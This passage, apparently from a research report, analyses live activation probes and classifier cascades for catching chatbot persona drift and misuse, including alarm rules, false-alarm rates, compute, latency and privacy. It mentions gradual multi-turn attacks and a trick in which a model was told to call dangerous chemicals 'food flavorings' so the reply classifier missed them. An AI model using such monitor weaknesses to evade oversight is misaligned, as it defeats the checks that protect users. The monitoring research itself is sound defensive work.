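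The list would probably grow as failures came to light. A complaint or an unusual score would lead a reviewer to a new kind of failure, and the developer would label examples and train a probe for it. The probe would help later users, but the first ones to meet each failure would have little protection. Simulated conversations and replays of past chats can provide some of the first examples of a failure before anyone is hurt.

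## When should the alarm sound, and how often would it be wrong?

A drift monitor scores each of the model's replies, and the operator needs a rule for when those scores should trigger an alarm. An alarm at the first slight dip will catch drift early but interrupt many harmless conversations. Requiring stronger evidence will reduce these interruptions, but some alarms will then come after the harm. Because harmful drift is probably rare, even a very low false positive rate can produce more false alarms than true ones.

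### Three alarm rules

The examples below use an invented score similar to the projection onto the Assistant Axis. A score of 3 is normal, and a lower score means the model has moved further from its default character.

The simplest rule is a fixed threshold, such as an alarm whenever a reply scores below 1.5. It doesn't require storing earlier scores, and it reacts at once to a sharp fall. But it misses a long run of replies at 1.8, and a single odd reply at 1.4 sets it off even if the next one scores 3.

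Another rule uses a different threshold for each type of conversation. If replies average 3 in coding conversations, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and 2 in therapy-like conversations, with a standard deviation of 0.4, thresholds set three standard deviations below the average would be 2.1 and 0.8. A reply that scored 1.9 would then raise an alarm in a coding conversation but not in a therapy-like one. This should prevent many false alarms, since Lu and colleagues found that scores fell much further in therapy-like and philosophical conversations than in coding ones.

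However, if a model regularly drifts in therapy-like conversations, the average for those conversations already includes drift, so the most lenient threshold applies where harm may be most likely. To avoid this, the operator would have to calculate the average from conversations that people had checked and found harmless. Conversations also change type. In *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026), the psychiatrist Marlynn Wei describes "relational drift", in which people who use a chatbot for everything else gradually start asking it for life advice. A coding session that turned personal at the fortieth message would switch to the lenient threshold just as the risk increased.

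The third rule, the cumulative sum, adds up evidence over several replies:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + d_t − k)

Here d_t, the shortfall at turn t, is the normal score minus the score of that reply, and k allows for ordinary variation. The sum S starts at zero and can't go below it. The alarm sounds when S rises above a limit, h. The table shows the rule applied to six invented turns, with k = 0.5 and h = 2.

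| Turn | Score | Shortfall d | d − k | Sum S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 2.1 |

The dip at turn 2 raises the sum slightly, and the nearly normal reply at turn 3 cancels that increase. The scores stay low from turn 4, and the alarm sounds at turn 6. A fixed threshold of 1.5 would never have triggered an alarm because no score falls below it. A single reply at 1.4 among normal ones would trigger the fixed threshold but raise the sum only to 1.1, and three replies at 3 would then return the sum to zero.

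The sum also roughly indicates when the trouble began. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026), which uses the method to find disguised attacks in prompts, takes the last reset to zero as its estimate. Here the last reset is at turn 3, so a reviewer could start reading at turn 4.

E. S. Page published the cumulative sum in 1954, and later work proved that it detects a change as quickly as possible for a given rate of false alarms. The classical proof assumes that successive scores are independent, but replies in a conversation depend on each other. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests looking instead for a change in how each output depends on the ones before it. An operator would first have to learn how each score usually depends on earlier ones in harmless conversations.

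### The price of an early alarm

A higher limit h delays the alarm. If every reply falls short by 1.2, the sum grows by 0.7 a turn, so the alarm sounds on the third such reply with h = 2 and on the sixth with h = 4. The higher limit allows a harmless conversation more time to return to normal, but a user whose conversation is going wrong receives three more bad replies before the alarm sounds.

Waiting for later replies helps only if they add evidence. They may add little if, as the regressions on the Assistant Axis suggest, a reply's position depends mostly on the user's latest message. In the extreme case, every reply to a distressed message scores 1 and every reply to a coding question scores 3. The first distressed message raises the sum to 1.5, below the limit of 2, so the alarm sounds only after the second. A fixed threshold of 1.5 would have triggered the alarm on the first reply,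 when the score was already as low as it would go. The second distressed message raises the sum to 3, and it would still be above the limit during the next coding question, when the model had already recovered.

The cumulative sum is more useful when pressure builds up. In one example from *Drift No More?*, Llama 3.1 8B had to follow fixed constraints, including a word limit, while the user's instructions increasingly conflicted with them. It exceeded the word limit on the second and third turns and complied again after a reminder on the fourth. An operator unsure which kind of drift to expect could use both rules and sound the alarm when either fires, but would then get the false alarms from both.

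Both rules need a reliable baseline, and the start of a conversation may not provide one. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, had three models keep track of budgets, stock and similar records over 100 turns. Their accuracy fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 within about 20 turns, even when the questions got no harder, so the decline began before a detector could establish a baseline. There was little sign of the decline in the text of the replies, and GPT-4o-mini's repeated answers to the same question became more alike as its accuracy fell.

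Şenol then removed this early collapse by giving the models a correct summary of the records at each turn, and tested whether detectors could detect planned increases in difficulty. A cumulative sum on accuracy, with settings chosen on GPT-4o-mini, detected only 6 of 18 changes within 33 turns on one of the two other models and 1 of 18 on the second. This was partly because the detector couldn't raise an alarm before turn 40. A later version without that delay detected 14 of 18 on Llama 3 70B but also raised alarms in 3 of 12 dialogues where the difficulty had not changed.

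Part of the problem is that one conversation provides little data. Şenol calculates that if a model is normally right 80% of the time, its accuracy must fall by about 24 percentage points for a detector that averages 20 turns, with a 5% false alarm rate, to have an 80% chance of catching the drop. Pooling six conversations reduces this to about 10 points. An operator can therefore notice a decline that affects many users more easily than one that affects a single user. Activation scores may do better, because a graded score carries more information than a right or wrong answer, but nobody has run the same test on them.

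### How much warning monitors give

Lead time is the number of turns between the alarm and the harm:

lead = turn of first harmful reply − turn of alarm

In the six-turn example, the lead time would be 2 turns if the first harmful reply came at turn 8, and −1 if it came at turn 5. Lead time means little unless the false positive rate is reported alongside it, because a monitor that fired on the first turn of every conversation would have the longest possible lead time.

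In *SafeDream*, Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested an alarm for attacks that wear down a model over several turns, measuring when it sounded and how often it was wrong. Before each reply, their system reads an activation from Qwen2.5 7B, converts it to a risk score and adds the score to a cumulative sum. If the sum is high but still below the level that triggers the alarm, a small network simulates the next three turns, once with messages from attackers and once with messages from ordinary users. If the attackers' messages raise the simulated sum much more than the ordinary users' messages do, the system sounds the alarm early.

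Across three test sets, the system raised the alarm on average 1.06 to 1.20 turns before the first harmful reply, and it flagged 6.6% to 8.0% of harmless conversations. Five text classifiers that evaluated each turn separately raised the alarm after that reply on average. A lead of one turn is short but would be enough to block the reply. Even an alarm on the same turn as the harmful reply would be in time, because the system reads the user's message before the model answers.

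The system's cumulative sum reduces false alarms but delays detection. Without it, the lead on the main test set rose from 1.11 to 1.49 turns and the share of attacks caught rose from 88.7% to 93.8%, but the false positive rate rose from 7.9% to 13.8%. Without the simulated futures, the lead fell to 0.53 turns. The conversations in the main set were simulated attacks averaging about five turns, so these results can't show how early the system would detect a model drifting over hundreds of turns with a user who meant no harm.

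Other studies suggest that activations give only short notice. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested a probe on AI agents under pressure to leak information. The probe could detect which step was about to leak it, but could not predict early in an episode whether it would end in a leak. *PsychoPass* (2026), which analyses text rather than activations, used the first four turns of six-turn attacks to predict which would succeed, with an AUROC of only about 0.65.

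A high AUROC doesn't guarantee an early alarm either. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict when a model would get stuck repeating itself within a reply. They set each threshold so that no more than 5% of healthy replies in a separate validation set raised an alarm. The median first alarm came 137 to 232 tokens (roughly 100 to 170 words) before the repetition started in two models, but after it started in the third. In one model, probes at every layer had an AUROC above 0.96, but the best layer's probe flagged seven times as much of the text just before the repetition as the worst layer's. A rule that fired only when a reply reached the maximum length had an almost perfect AUROC, though it could never warn of repetition in advance.

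Differences in length can also inflate a conversation monitor's score. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, point out that in a version of the CoSafe test set, every gradual attack had three user messages and every comparison conversation had one, so a monitor could get a perfect score just by counting messages. They built a new test set in which every conversation had eight messages.

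There is little outside evidence about alarm timing on live services. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* reports on an October 2026 test by the non-profit Common Sense Media, which used more than a dozen accounts to check the alerts ChatGPT sends to parents. When testers posing as teenagers discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, alerts often came late or not at all, and only accounts with weeks of such conversations triggered any. OpenAI disputes the result, saying that alerts can take hours to become active after accounts are linked and that most of the testing may have ended before then. Outsiders can't tell whether the late and missing alerts were due to this activation delay, a cautious alarm rule or missed detections.

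Nobody appears to have published a lead time for persona drift in real conversations.

### Why most alarms may be false

The share of alarms that are correct, called precision, depends heavily on how common the problem is. Suppose 100 out of 1,000,000 conversations drift into harm, and the monitor catches 80% of those and flags 0.05% of the harmless ones. We chose 0.05% to match the flag rate Anthropic reported on live queries. The monitor raises 80 true alarms and about 500 false ones, so its precision is 80/580, or about 14%.

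That calculation allows the monitor one chance of a false alarm per conversation. A drift monitor checks every reply. If each of 50 replies has an independent 0.05% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.0005)^50 ≈ 2.5%

| | 0.05% per conversation | 0.05% per turn, 50 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Drifting conversations caught | 80 | 80 |
| Harmless conversations flagged | about 500 | about 24,700 |
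| Precision | about 14% | about 0.3% |

The monitor flags about six harmless conversations for each harmful one in the first case, and about 300 in the second. Six might be acceptable if a person reviews each alarm, but much less so if the alarm ends the conversation. The figure of 300 assumes that turns are independent. Real scores from neighbouring turns resemble each other, so false alarms would cluster in fewer conversations. If turns were independent, the operator would have to cut the false positive rate to about 0.001% per turn to get back to 0.05% per conversation, and the stricter threshold would miss more real drift.

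The figure of 100 drifting conversations in a million is invented, and precision depends heavily on it. With the same rates per conversation, precision would be about 62% if 1,000 in a million drifted and under 2% if only ten did.

Published precision figures can mislead for the same reason. *Peak + Accumulation* (2026) describes a detector that looks for suspicious phrases across a conversation. It caught 534 of 588 attacks and flagged 121 of 10,066 harmless conversations, for a precision of 81.5%. But attacks made up 5.5% of the test set, and if they made up 1 in 10,000 conversations, the same error rates would give a precision of about 0.75%. The 7.9% false positive rate that Yan and colleagues report would produce about 79,000 false alarms per million harmless conversations. However, their harmless examples shared topics with the attacks and were probably harder to judge than ordinary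 chat.

An operator can measure false positives more easily than misses because harmless conversations are plentiful. If 6,000 of them produced no alarm, the false-positive rate would be below 0.05% with about 95% confidence, by the 3/n rule.

*Pre-Crime for Agents* proposes using two thresholds to cope with low precision. A lenient one, applied at every step, sends doubtful cases for review. A strict one, applied to the whole episode, stops the agent and should rarely fire. The paper also recommends giving the reviewer information the probe lacked, because a second check on the same input adds little.

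### How common are conversations in crisis?

The best public estimates come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published that October.

| Possible sign | Users active in a week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent (for messages, also suicidal thoughts) | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

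The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converts the first two user rates into about 560,000 and 1.2 million people a week, based on 800 million weekly users. OpenAI warns that the estimates may change substantially as its methods improve. It also compares detection to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, the same proportion as in the illustration above. Even a highly accurate test for such a disease may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

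OpenAI does not seem to have updated these rates. Its *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users but gives no new estimate of how many are in crisis. If the share with signs of suicidal planning had stayed the same, about 1.35 million users a week would show them. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports a newer figure, from October 2026, for how the models behave. In long simulated conversations about self-harm, OpenAI's newer models followed its safety policies in roughly 99% of responses, compared with 86% for an earlier model. Mills Rodrigo blames much of the shortage of public data on deliberate secrecy by the companies.

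Users show signs of crisis far more often than the model fails. If 0.05% of messages show suicidal thoughts and the model answers 1% of those badly, each million messages will include 500 that show suicidal thoughts and five bad replies to them. A monitor that flagged exactly those 500 messages would detect distress perfectly, but 99% of its flags would be false alarms if its purpose were to catch bad replies. A drift probe that had mostly learned to recognise distressed users would have the same weakness.

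Clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time when they judged whether ChatGPT's responses in these areas were desirable. One clinician would count some alarms as false that another would count as correct, so nobody can measure a monitor's precision exactly.

### Who gets the false alarms?

A false positive rate is an average over all users, but the false alarms would fall mainly on those whose harmless conversations look like drift. The Assistant Axis experiments suggest that philosophers, novelists and people who confide in a chatbot would be interrupted more than programmers. The phrase detector in *Peak + Accumulation* used no activations, yet its false alarms came from similar conversations, namely role-play, discussions of what AI can do and creative writing involving authority figures.

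Even with an overall rate of 0.05%, these groups could get false alarms far more often. If all the false alarms fell on the 2% of conversations that most resemble drift, 2.5% of those conversations would trigger one. Someone who had one such conversation every day would be wrongly interrupted about nine times a year, while most other users would never be wrongly interrupted.

The harm from an interruption also varies. A novelist may lose her place in a scene and switch to another tool. A philosopher may no longer be able to discuss machine consciousness with the chatbot. A person who has just described a suicidal thought, and was getting a good answer, may take the interruption as a sign that it was wrong to speak.

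Human review can't prevent all the effects of a false alarm if the user is told about the alarm before the review. When OpenAI's automated monitoring detects that a user who has named a trusted contact may be talking seriously about self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. Trained staff then review the case and decide whether to send the notification. They can stop a mistaken one, but the user has already seen the warning.

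A more lenient threshold for distressed users would interrupt them less often, but it would also miss more conversations in which the model was harming them. To choose a threshold, an operator needs the rates of false alarms and missed harms for each group of users. A test on 1,000 harmless conversations with grieving users might produce 25 false alarms, a 2.5% rate that would hardly show in an average over millions of chats about code and recipes.

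## How much computing and delay does a live probe add?

The probe itself adds almost no computing. Most of the added computing and delay comes from what the software does after a high score. An operator can set a lower alarm threshold if an alarm leads to a second check instead of an interruption, as in a cascade that begins with a probe.

The best-documented example is Constitutional Classifiers++, the system that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested on Claude traffic over the winter of 2025 to 2026.

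### How Anthropic's cascade works

Anthropic's original system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), used one text classifier to read the user's prompt and another to read the reply as the model wrote it. Together they added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. Attackers also exploited the separation, for example by telling the model to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings" so that the reply looked harmless to the second classifier, which had not read the prompt.

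Cunningham, Wei and colleagues replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier, which reads each reply together with the conversation that led to it. It was harder to fool but used 50% more computing, because a larger model had to check the replies. They then put a smaller text classifier in front of it to screen the traffic, and later replaced that classifier with a linear probe on all layers of the guarded model.

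In the final version, the probe scores every exchange while Claude Sonnet 4.5 is writing. If the score passes a threshold, the software sends the exchange to a text classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, and combines the two raw scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The final score gives the probe a weight of 0.55 and the classifier 0.45, even though the classifier is a much larger model. Suppose a chemistry student's question gets 2 from the probe and −3 from the classifier. The final score is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25, so a system with a threshold of zero would let the reply continue. If the classifier's score were −2, the final score would be 0.2 and the system would stop the reply.

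During the month of shadow deployment, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system would have refused 0.05%. Per million exchanges, that is 55,000 second checks and 500 refusals, so the second check cleared about 99% of the exchanges the probe flagged.

The table compares the four systems. The overhead column sets the original design at 100.

| System | Compute overhead | Serious weaknesses found | Attack attempts | Live traffic refused |
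|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade of probe and text classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

An overhead of 3.5 means 3.5% of the original design's overhead, not 3.5% of the compute used to run Claude. If the original design added 23.7% to that compute, the final one adds about 0.8%. Anthropic gives a similar figure, roughly 1%, for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0. The same classifier would add a larger percentage to a smaller model, which takes less compute to run.

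The evidence that the system that uses the least computing is also the hardest to break is weaker than it looks in the table. If that system were as vulnerable as the cascade of two text classifiers, 198,000 attempts would reveal 1.7 serious weaknesses on average, and one or none about half the time. A safer conclusion is that reducing the computing did not noticeably weaken the protection.

The probe did not clearly reduce refusals either. Anthropic advertises an 87% drop, from 0.38% in the original publication to 0.05%. But the team's rebuilt version of the original system had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, and the two intermediate systems refused less than the new one. The four systems ran at different times and did not all guard the same model, so small differences in their refusal rates may mean little.

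### Where the savings came from

A simple formula explains most of the difference between the two cascades. Let the cost of running the large classifier on all traffic be 1. If screening costs c, and a share e of the traffic goes on to the large classifier, the total is

cost = c + e

In the cascade of two text classifiers, the smaller one used about a third as much compute as the larger one and sent about 10% of traffic on to it. The total was therefore 0.33 + 0.10, or 0.43, of the compute needed to run the larger classifier on all traffic, and screening accounted for 77% of that total. A probe uses almost no compute for screening and sends on 5.5% of traffic, so its total is 0.055. The cascade thus uses about 7.9 times as much compute as the probe setup, which matches the eightfold saving that Cunningham and colleagues report.

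They also report a fortyfold reduction in computing compared with the single exchange classifier. Part of that reduction came from a newer classifier model and more efficient software, which had already cut computing to a third without probes.

When screening takes almost no compute, the added compute depends on how often the second check runs. If checking 5.5% of traffic adds about 1% to the compute needed to run the model, checking all of it would add about 18%. A drift monitor on a companion app, where many harmless conversations are emotional, might send 30% of its traffic to the second check. That would add between 5% and 6%, still much less than the original classifiers added.

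That estimate is based on escalated conversations of ordinary length, but the ones a drift monitor picks out may well be longer. Suppose a service has 95 conversations of 1,000 tokens and five of 50,000, and the monitor escalates only the five long ones. A text classifier would then read 5% of the conversations but 72% of the text. Since the computing it needs grows with the amount it reads, the 5% escalation rate would understate the added computing.

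A cascade also misses every harmful exchange that the probe scores below its threshold, because those exchanges never reach the better classifier. If the probe forwards 95% of harmful exchanges and the second check confirms 90% of those, the system catches 85.5%. Lowering the probe's threshold forwards more harmful exchanges, but the operator then has to run more second checks.

### Why the probe and the classifier work better together

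Averaging the two detectors helps only if they sometimes make different mistakes, whatever the weights.

Cunningham and colleagues used about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges to compare a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with two text classifiers. One classifier was built from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the other was about a third of its size. The probe let through fewer attacks than the smaller classifier and nearly matched the larger one, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

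The researchers also found that the probe and the larger text classifier ranked the attacks less similarly than the two text classifiers did. Averaging the probe with the larger classifier let through the fewest attacks, far fewer than either alone, while averaging the two text classifiers helped only a little. The researchers picked the best weights for each pair on the same data they used to compare the pairs, which makes the results look better than they should. But equal weights did almost as well for the pair with the probe, so the choice of weights can't explain much of that pair's gain.

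On the same data, a cascade of the probe and the larger classifier could let through fewer attacks than the classifier alone while using a hundredth of the computing. The production system sends a larger share of traffic, 5.5%, to the classifier, so it uses about an eighteenth of the computing needed to run the classifier on everything.

These findings concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the detectors were trained on thousands of examples. A probe and a text classifier might also make different mistakes about persona drift, but someone would have to measure that before choosing how to weight the two.

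### How many operations a probe needs

For each number it reads, a linear probe performs one multiplication and one addition. A probe on L layers with d numbers each therefore needs

operations per token = 2 × L × d

Cunningham and colleagues use the example of Gemma 3 27B, which they describe as having 46 layers and a width of 4,096. With those dimensions, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. A language model with N parameters needs roughly 2N operations per token, so they estimate that running a small external model, Gemma 3 4B, would take about 8 billion.

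They use 46 layers and a width of 4,096, but Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers and a width of 5,376, so the probe needs about 667,000 operations. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) takes both correct figures from the model's published code. Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists parameter counts and describes the architecture but gives neither figure. The 46 layers fit the previous generation's 27B model, which has a width of 4,608 according to *Gemma 2* (2024). The 4,096 may be the combined size of that model's 32 attention heads, which have 128 numbers each.

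The mistake hardly affects the argument. The language part of Gemma 3 4B has about 3.9 billion parameters and needs about 7.8 billion operations per token, which is 12,000 times as many as the probe needs. The original figures imply 21,000 times. Gemma 3 27B needs about 54 billion operations per token, so the probe adds roughly 0.001% to the computation of the model it monitors, while the external model would add about 14%.

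Running 20 such probes, one for each of 20 kinds of failure, would take about 13 million operations per token, or 0.025% of the model's own computation. The Assistant Axis takes only about 11,000 operations per token because it uses a single layer. Lu and colleagues averaged the activations over a reply before projecting them onto the axis, but a live monitor can project each token's activations and average the results. Both methods give the same answer, and the second requires the monitor to keep only a running total and a count.

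### Scoring a reply while the model writes it

Chatbots show a reply word by word, so a monitor that waits for the end can only judge what the user has already read. Cunningham and colleagues score each token as it appears and smooth the scores with an exponential moving average, in which a weight, a, sets how fast the average reacts:

new average = (1 − a) × old average + a × new score

With a = 0.2, a single token that scores 10 raises the average from 0 to only 2, and later tokens that score 0 bring it back down. If consecutive tokens each score 10, the average passes a threshold of 5 at the fourth token.

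Earlier text also affects the timing. If it was so plainly innocent that the average had fallen to −20, the same run of tens would need five more tokens to reach the threshold. An operator can limit this effect by setting a fixed floor for the average.

Persona drift may show only faintly in each token, so a monitor for it needs a slower average. With a = 0.004, the average draws mainly on the last several hundred tokens, and the software still stores only one number. But after the scores change, the average would take about 173 tokens, or roughly 130 words, to move halfway to its new level. A monitor with this setting could easily need most of a reply to react, however fast the computer is.

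### Where delay comes from

The probe's own calculation takes almost no time. Its score for a token is ready as soon as the model has computed the last layer, which is also when the model is ready to choose the next token. The software does not have to store the activations from all 62 layers, because it can add each layer's part of the weighted sum as that layer finishes.

Users notice a delay when the service holds text back. A service that checks 16 tokens before showing any must wait until the model has written all 16. If the model writes 50 tokens a second, an invented but plausible speed, the reply would start about a third of a second late and then continue at its normal pace. Holding back the 173 tokens of the slow average would delay the reply by about three and a half seconds.

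The second check in a cascade can take longer because the classifier usually has to process the whole conversation when the probe first triggers it. At 10,000 tokens a second, a 20,000-token conversation takes two seconds. A text classifier that runs from the start of a conversation can save its work and process only the new tokens each time. Cunningham and colleagues rely on this caching to keep the computing for their exchange classifier manageable.

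A two-second wait for 5.5% of exchanges averages 0.11 seconds across all traffic, but the waits would fall mostly on users whose conversations resemble the problem the probe is meant to detect. A grieving user, for example, might wait two extra seconds for a reply to every message about the death.

The service can avoid the wait by showing the reply while the second check runs. At 50 tokens a second, the user would see another 100 tokens, about 75 words, before the system could stop the reply. In their tests on recorded attacks, Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as blocked if the classifier flags it at any point during the reply, which they acknowledge may understate how often attacks succeed. Half a set of weapon instructions may be of little use to an attacker, but even the first sentence of a reply could harm someone in a suicidal crisis.

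A drift monitor can more easily run a second check between turns, while the user reads the reply and types an answer. A check that starts when the reply ends can often finish before the user sends the next message. It would come too late to change that reply, but it could change what the service does next without making the user wait.

Cunningham and colleagues report how much computing their system uses but not the delay in milliseconds. The timings here illustrate how the parts of the delay add up, and an operator would have to measure the real values on its own servers.

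### Keeping the probe next to the model

A probe adds little overhead only if it runs on the machine that already holds the activations. Gemma 3 27B produces about 333,000 activation values per token (62 layers × 5,376 values). At two bytes each, they take up 667 kilobytes, while the token's text takes up a few bytes. If a server generates 1,000 tokens a second, sending every layer's activations to a monitor on another machine would take 667 megabytes a second. Sending one layer's would take about 11 megabytes a second, and a probe on the server would have to send only its score.

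Storing the activations is no easier, since those from a conversation of 32,768 tokens would take up about 22 gigabytes. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report*, the key-value cache, which is the model's working memory, adds about 19 gigabytes for a conversation of that length to the 54 gigabytes taken up by its weights.

When Cunningham and colleagues trained their probes, moving activations out of the chips' fast memory took so much longer than computing them that the researchers discarded the activations and recomputed them when needed. A developer who wants to investigate an alarm later would likewise do better to keep only the text and recompute the activations from it.

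Building a probe into the serving software also creates new ways for monitoring to fail. During development and red-teaming, Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the surrounding infrastructure could let attacks through even when the classifier was sound. They recommend testing the whole system wherever it runs. A company that serves one model on several kinds of chip, or through several partners, would have to confirm that the probe gets the same numbers in each place.

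### What the figures leave open about drift

The Anthropic system shows that it is practical for a large company to run a probe on every exchange with a leading model, but it is weaker evidence about long conversations. When the researchers analyzed probes on recorded attacks, they cut every conversation to at most 20,000 tokens, or about 15,000 English words. A hundred exchanges of 300 tokens each would exceed that limit. The shadow deployment did not shorten conversations this way, but its flag rate combines all traffic, so we can't tell from it how the probe behaved after several hours of conversation.

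The second stage would also need a different kind of classifier. A classifier for weapons misuse can often detect dangerous information from a few passages. A classifier for drift may have to compare the model's latest replies with its manner much earlier, or with the operator's initial instructions. This is a reason to give it the full conversation, although doing so takes the most computing.

A service might reduce the computation by having the classifier read only the last 20 messages and a short summary of the rest. It is uncertain how much the classifier would then miss, because Moore and colleagues tested how earlier messages affect a model's replies but not how they affect a classifier's judgment of those replies.

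### Anthropic's probes for cyberattacks

Some uses of a probe add no delay, because nothing waits for the result. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it announced six new probes to track different forms of cyber misuse. In a post published the same day, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues say that the probes measure activations while the model writes a response and help the company's safeguards team find misuse. They add that the company "may institute" real-time blocking of traffic.

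Carlini and colleagues had good reason for caution, because an attacker looking for vulnerabilities would ask for much the same work as their own team. In the same post, they report that Claude had found more than 500 serious vulnerabilities in open-source software, which the team was helping to fix. They warn that blocking would create friction for legitimate research and some defensive work.

A developer could introduce a drift probe in the same order, first using its scores to choose conversations for review, then interrupting users only once the error rates were known. The first stage would not protect users whose conversations were going wrong at the time, but it would produce labelled examples from real use, which are hard to get any other way.

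### Who can run a probe

Only someone running a model's weights can read its activations. For Claude or ChatGPT, that means the developer and any cloud company that hosts the model for it. For an openly available model such as Llama or Gemma, anyone with enough hardware can read the activations, but they can also run the model without a monitor.

Many companies that offer companion or wellness chatbots send their users' messages to another firm's model and get only text back, so they can't add a probe, even if they know their users better than the model's developer does. They could ask the developer to run one, but the developer would have to know how the chatbot is supposed to behave. If a company has instructed the model to play a sarcastic pirate, every reply may lie far from the default assistant, and a monitor built on the Assistant Axis would flag normal replies as drift. The developer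 would need to measure a separate baseline for that product and measure it again whenever the company changed its instructions.

Such a company could also run a small open model, feed it the same conversation and probe its activations. It would pay for an extra model on every token, and the probe would reflect how the small model represents the conversation. Oldfield and colleagues found that rereading a transcript preserved nearly everything a monitor could detect, but in their tests the same model did the rereading. For the same money, the company might do better with an ordinary text classifier, which it can keep when it switches to another provider.

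## What does live monitoring mean for users' privacy?

A model's operator already receives everything users type. A probe adds only an automatic judgment about each conversation, and how much this reduces users' privacy depends on what the operator does with that judgment.

The least intrusive choice is to compute a score and discard it, which leaves nothing that anyone could leak or hand to a court. Software has still evaluated a private conversation, though, and the user will notice if it intervenes.

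Storing the monitor's score creates a record about a person. If the score is linked to an account name and a date, someone who sees it may be able to infer the user's state of mind that day, even after the operator has deleted the conversation.

Storing the activations preserves far more information than storing only the monitor's score, because someone with a copy of the model may be able to turn the activations back into text. Letting a person read the conversation exposes everything in it to a stranger, but that person can correct a mistaken score.

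### Turning activations back into text

Activations are long lists of decimals, but they can in principle identify the text that produced them. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that in standard language models two different texts almost never produce the same activation at their last token. Activations change smoothly with the model's weights, so two texts can share an activation only for a vanishingly small set of weights. Randomly chosen starting weights have zero probability of falling in that set, and ordinary training doesn't move them into it. The researchers also compared the activations of 100,000 texts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two alike.

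Researchers have written a program that recovers a text from the activations a model produced while reading it. The program needs the model itself and the activation for every token at one layer. Each activation depends only on its own token and the ones before it, so the program tries tokens in the first position until the model produces the recorded activation, then moves on to the second position. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so recovering a 20-token text takes at most 20 × 50,000, or a million, trials. Guessing the whole text at once would involve about 10^94 possibilities.

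In practice the program needs far fewer trials, because it calculates which tokens would bring the activation closer to the recorded one. It recovered all 100 of the 20-token test prompts from GPT-2 Small exactly, in an average of 28 seconds each. It also recovered every token of 50 ten-token prompts from compressed versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, after trying about 0.2% of the vocabulary at each position. Each Llama prompt took about nine minutes. At that rate, a 1,000-token conversation would take about 15 hours on one graphics processor, assuming the time per token doesn't increase with length.

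The prompts were short and the models fairly small. An attacker who had only the last token's activation could not use the program. That activation is enough in principle to recover the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), which studies recovery from the last layer, also treats efficient computation as the remaining difficulty. Adding a little random noise to stored activations would not protect them, because the program still works if the noise is smaller than half the distance between the two closest candidates.

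An operator could store only the average of the activations for each reply, as Lu and colleagues did when they measured drift. The program would then lack the separate activations it needs, although the average may still reveal what the reply was about. A probe's score for each reply reveals much less, because the probe has reduced thousands of numbers to one.

Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that storing activations is in effect storing the user's words and should carry the same legal duties. They contrast this with a 2024 argument by Hamburg's data protection commissioner that a model's weights are not personal data. That argument concerned text used in training, whereas activations come from a live user's messages.

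### What a drift score suggests about the user

Most people never ask a chatbot how to make a nerve agent, so a misuse probe rarely flags their conversations. In the Assistant Axis experiments, models drifted most in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. A drift monitor would therefore register the most drift in conversations that people would least want others to know about.

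Someone with access to a stored probe score can infer something about the user, even though the probe measures the model's behaviour. Suppose 2% of users are in distress, and a monitor flags 60% of their conversations but only 2% of everyone else's. If 10,000 users have one conversation each, the monitor flags 120 of the 200 users in distress and 196 of the other 9,800. About 38% of flagged users are therefore in distress, compared with 2% of all users.

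Repeated flags would be stronger evidence of distress than a single flag. If flags on different days were independent, about 95% of users with two flags out of two conversations would be in distress. The real figure would be lower, because some novelists and philosophers would set off the monitor repeatedly. Even so, a year of scores could serve as a rough, unintended list of customers with mental health problems.

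### How long companies keep chats and scores

The terms for people who use the chatbots directly appear in OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026).

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chats | Until the user deletes them | No fixed limit; the user can delete them | 18 months by default |
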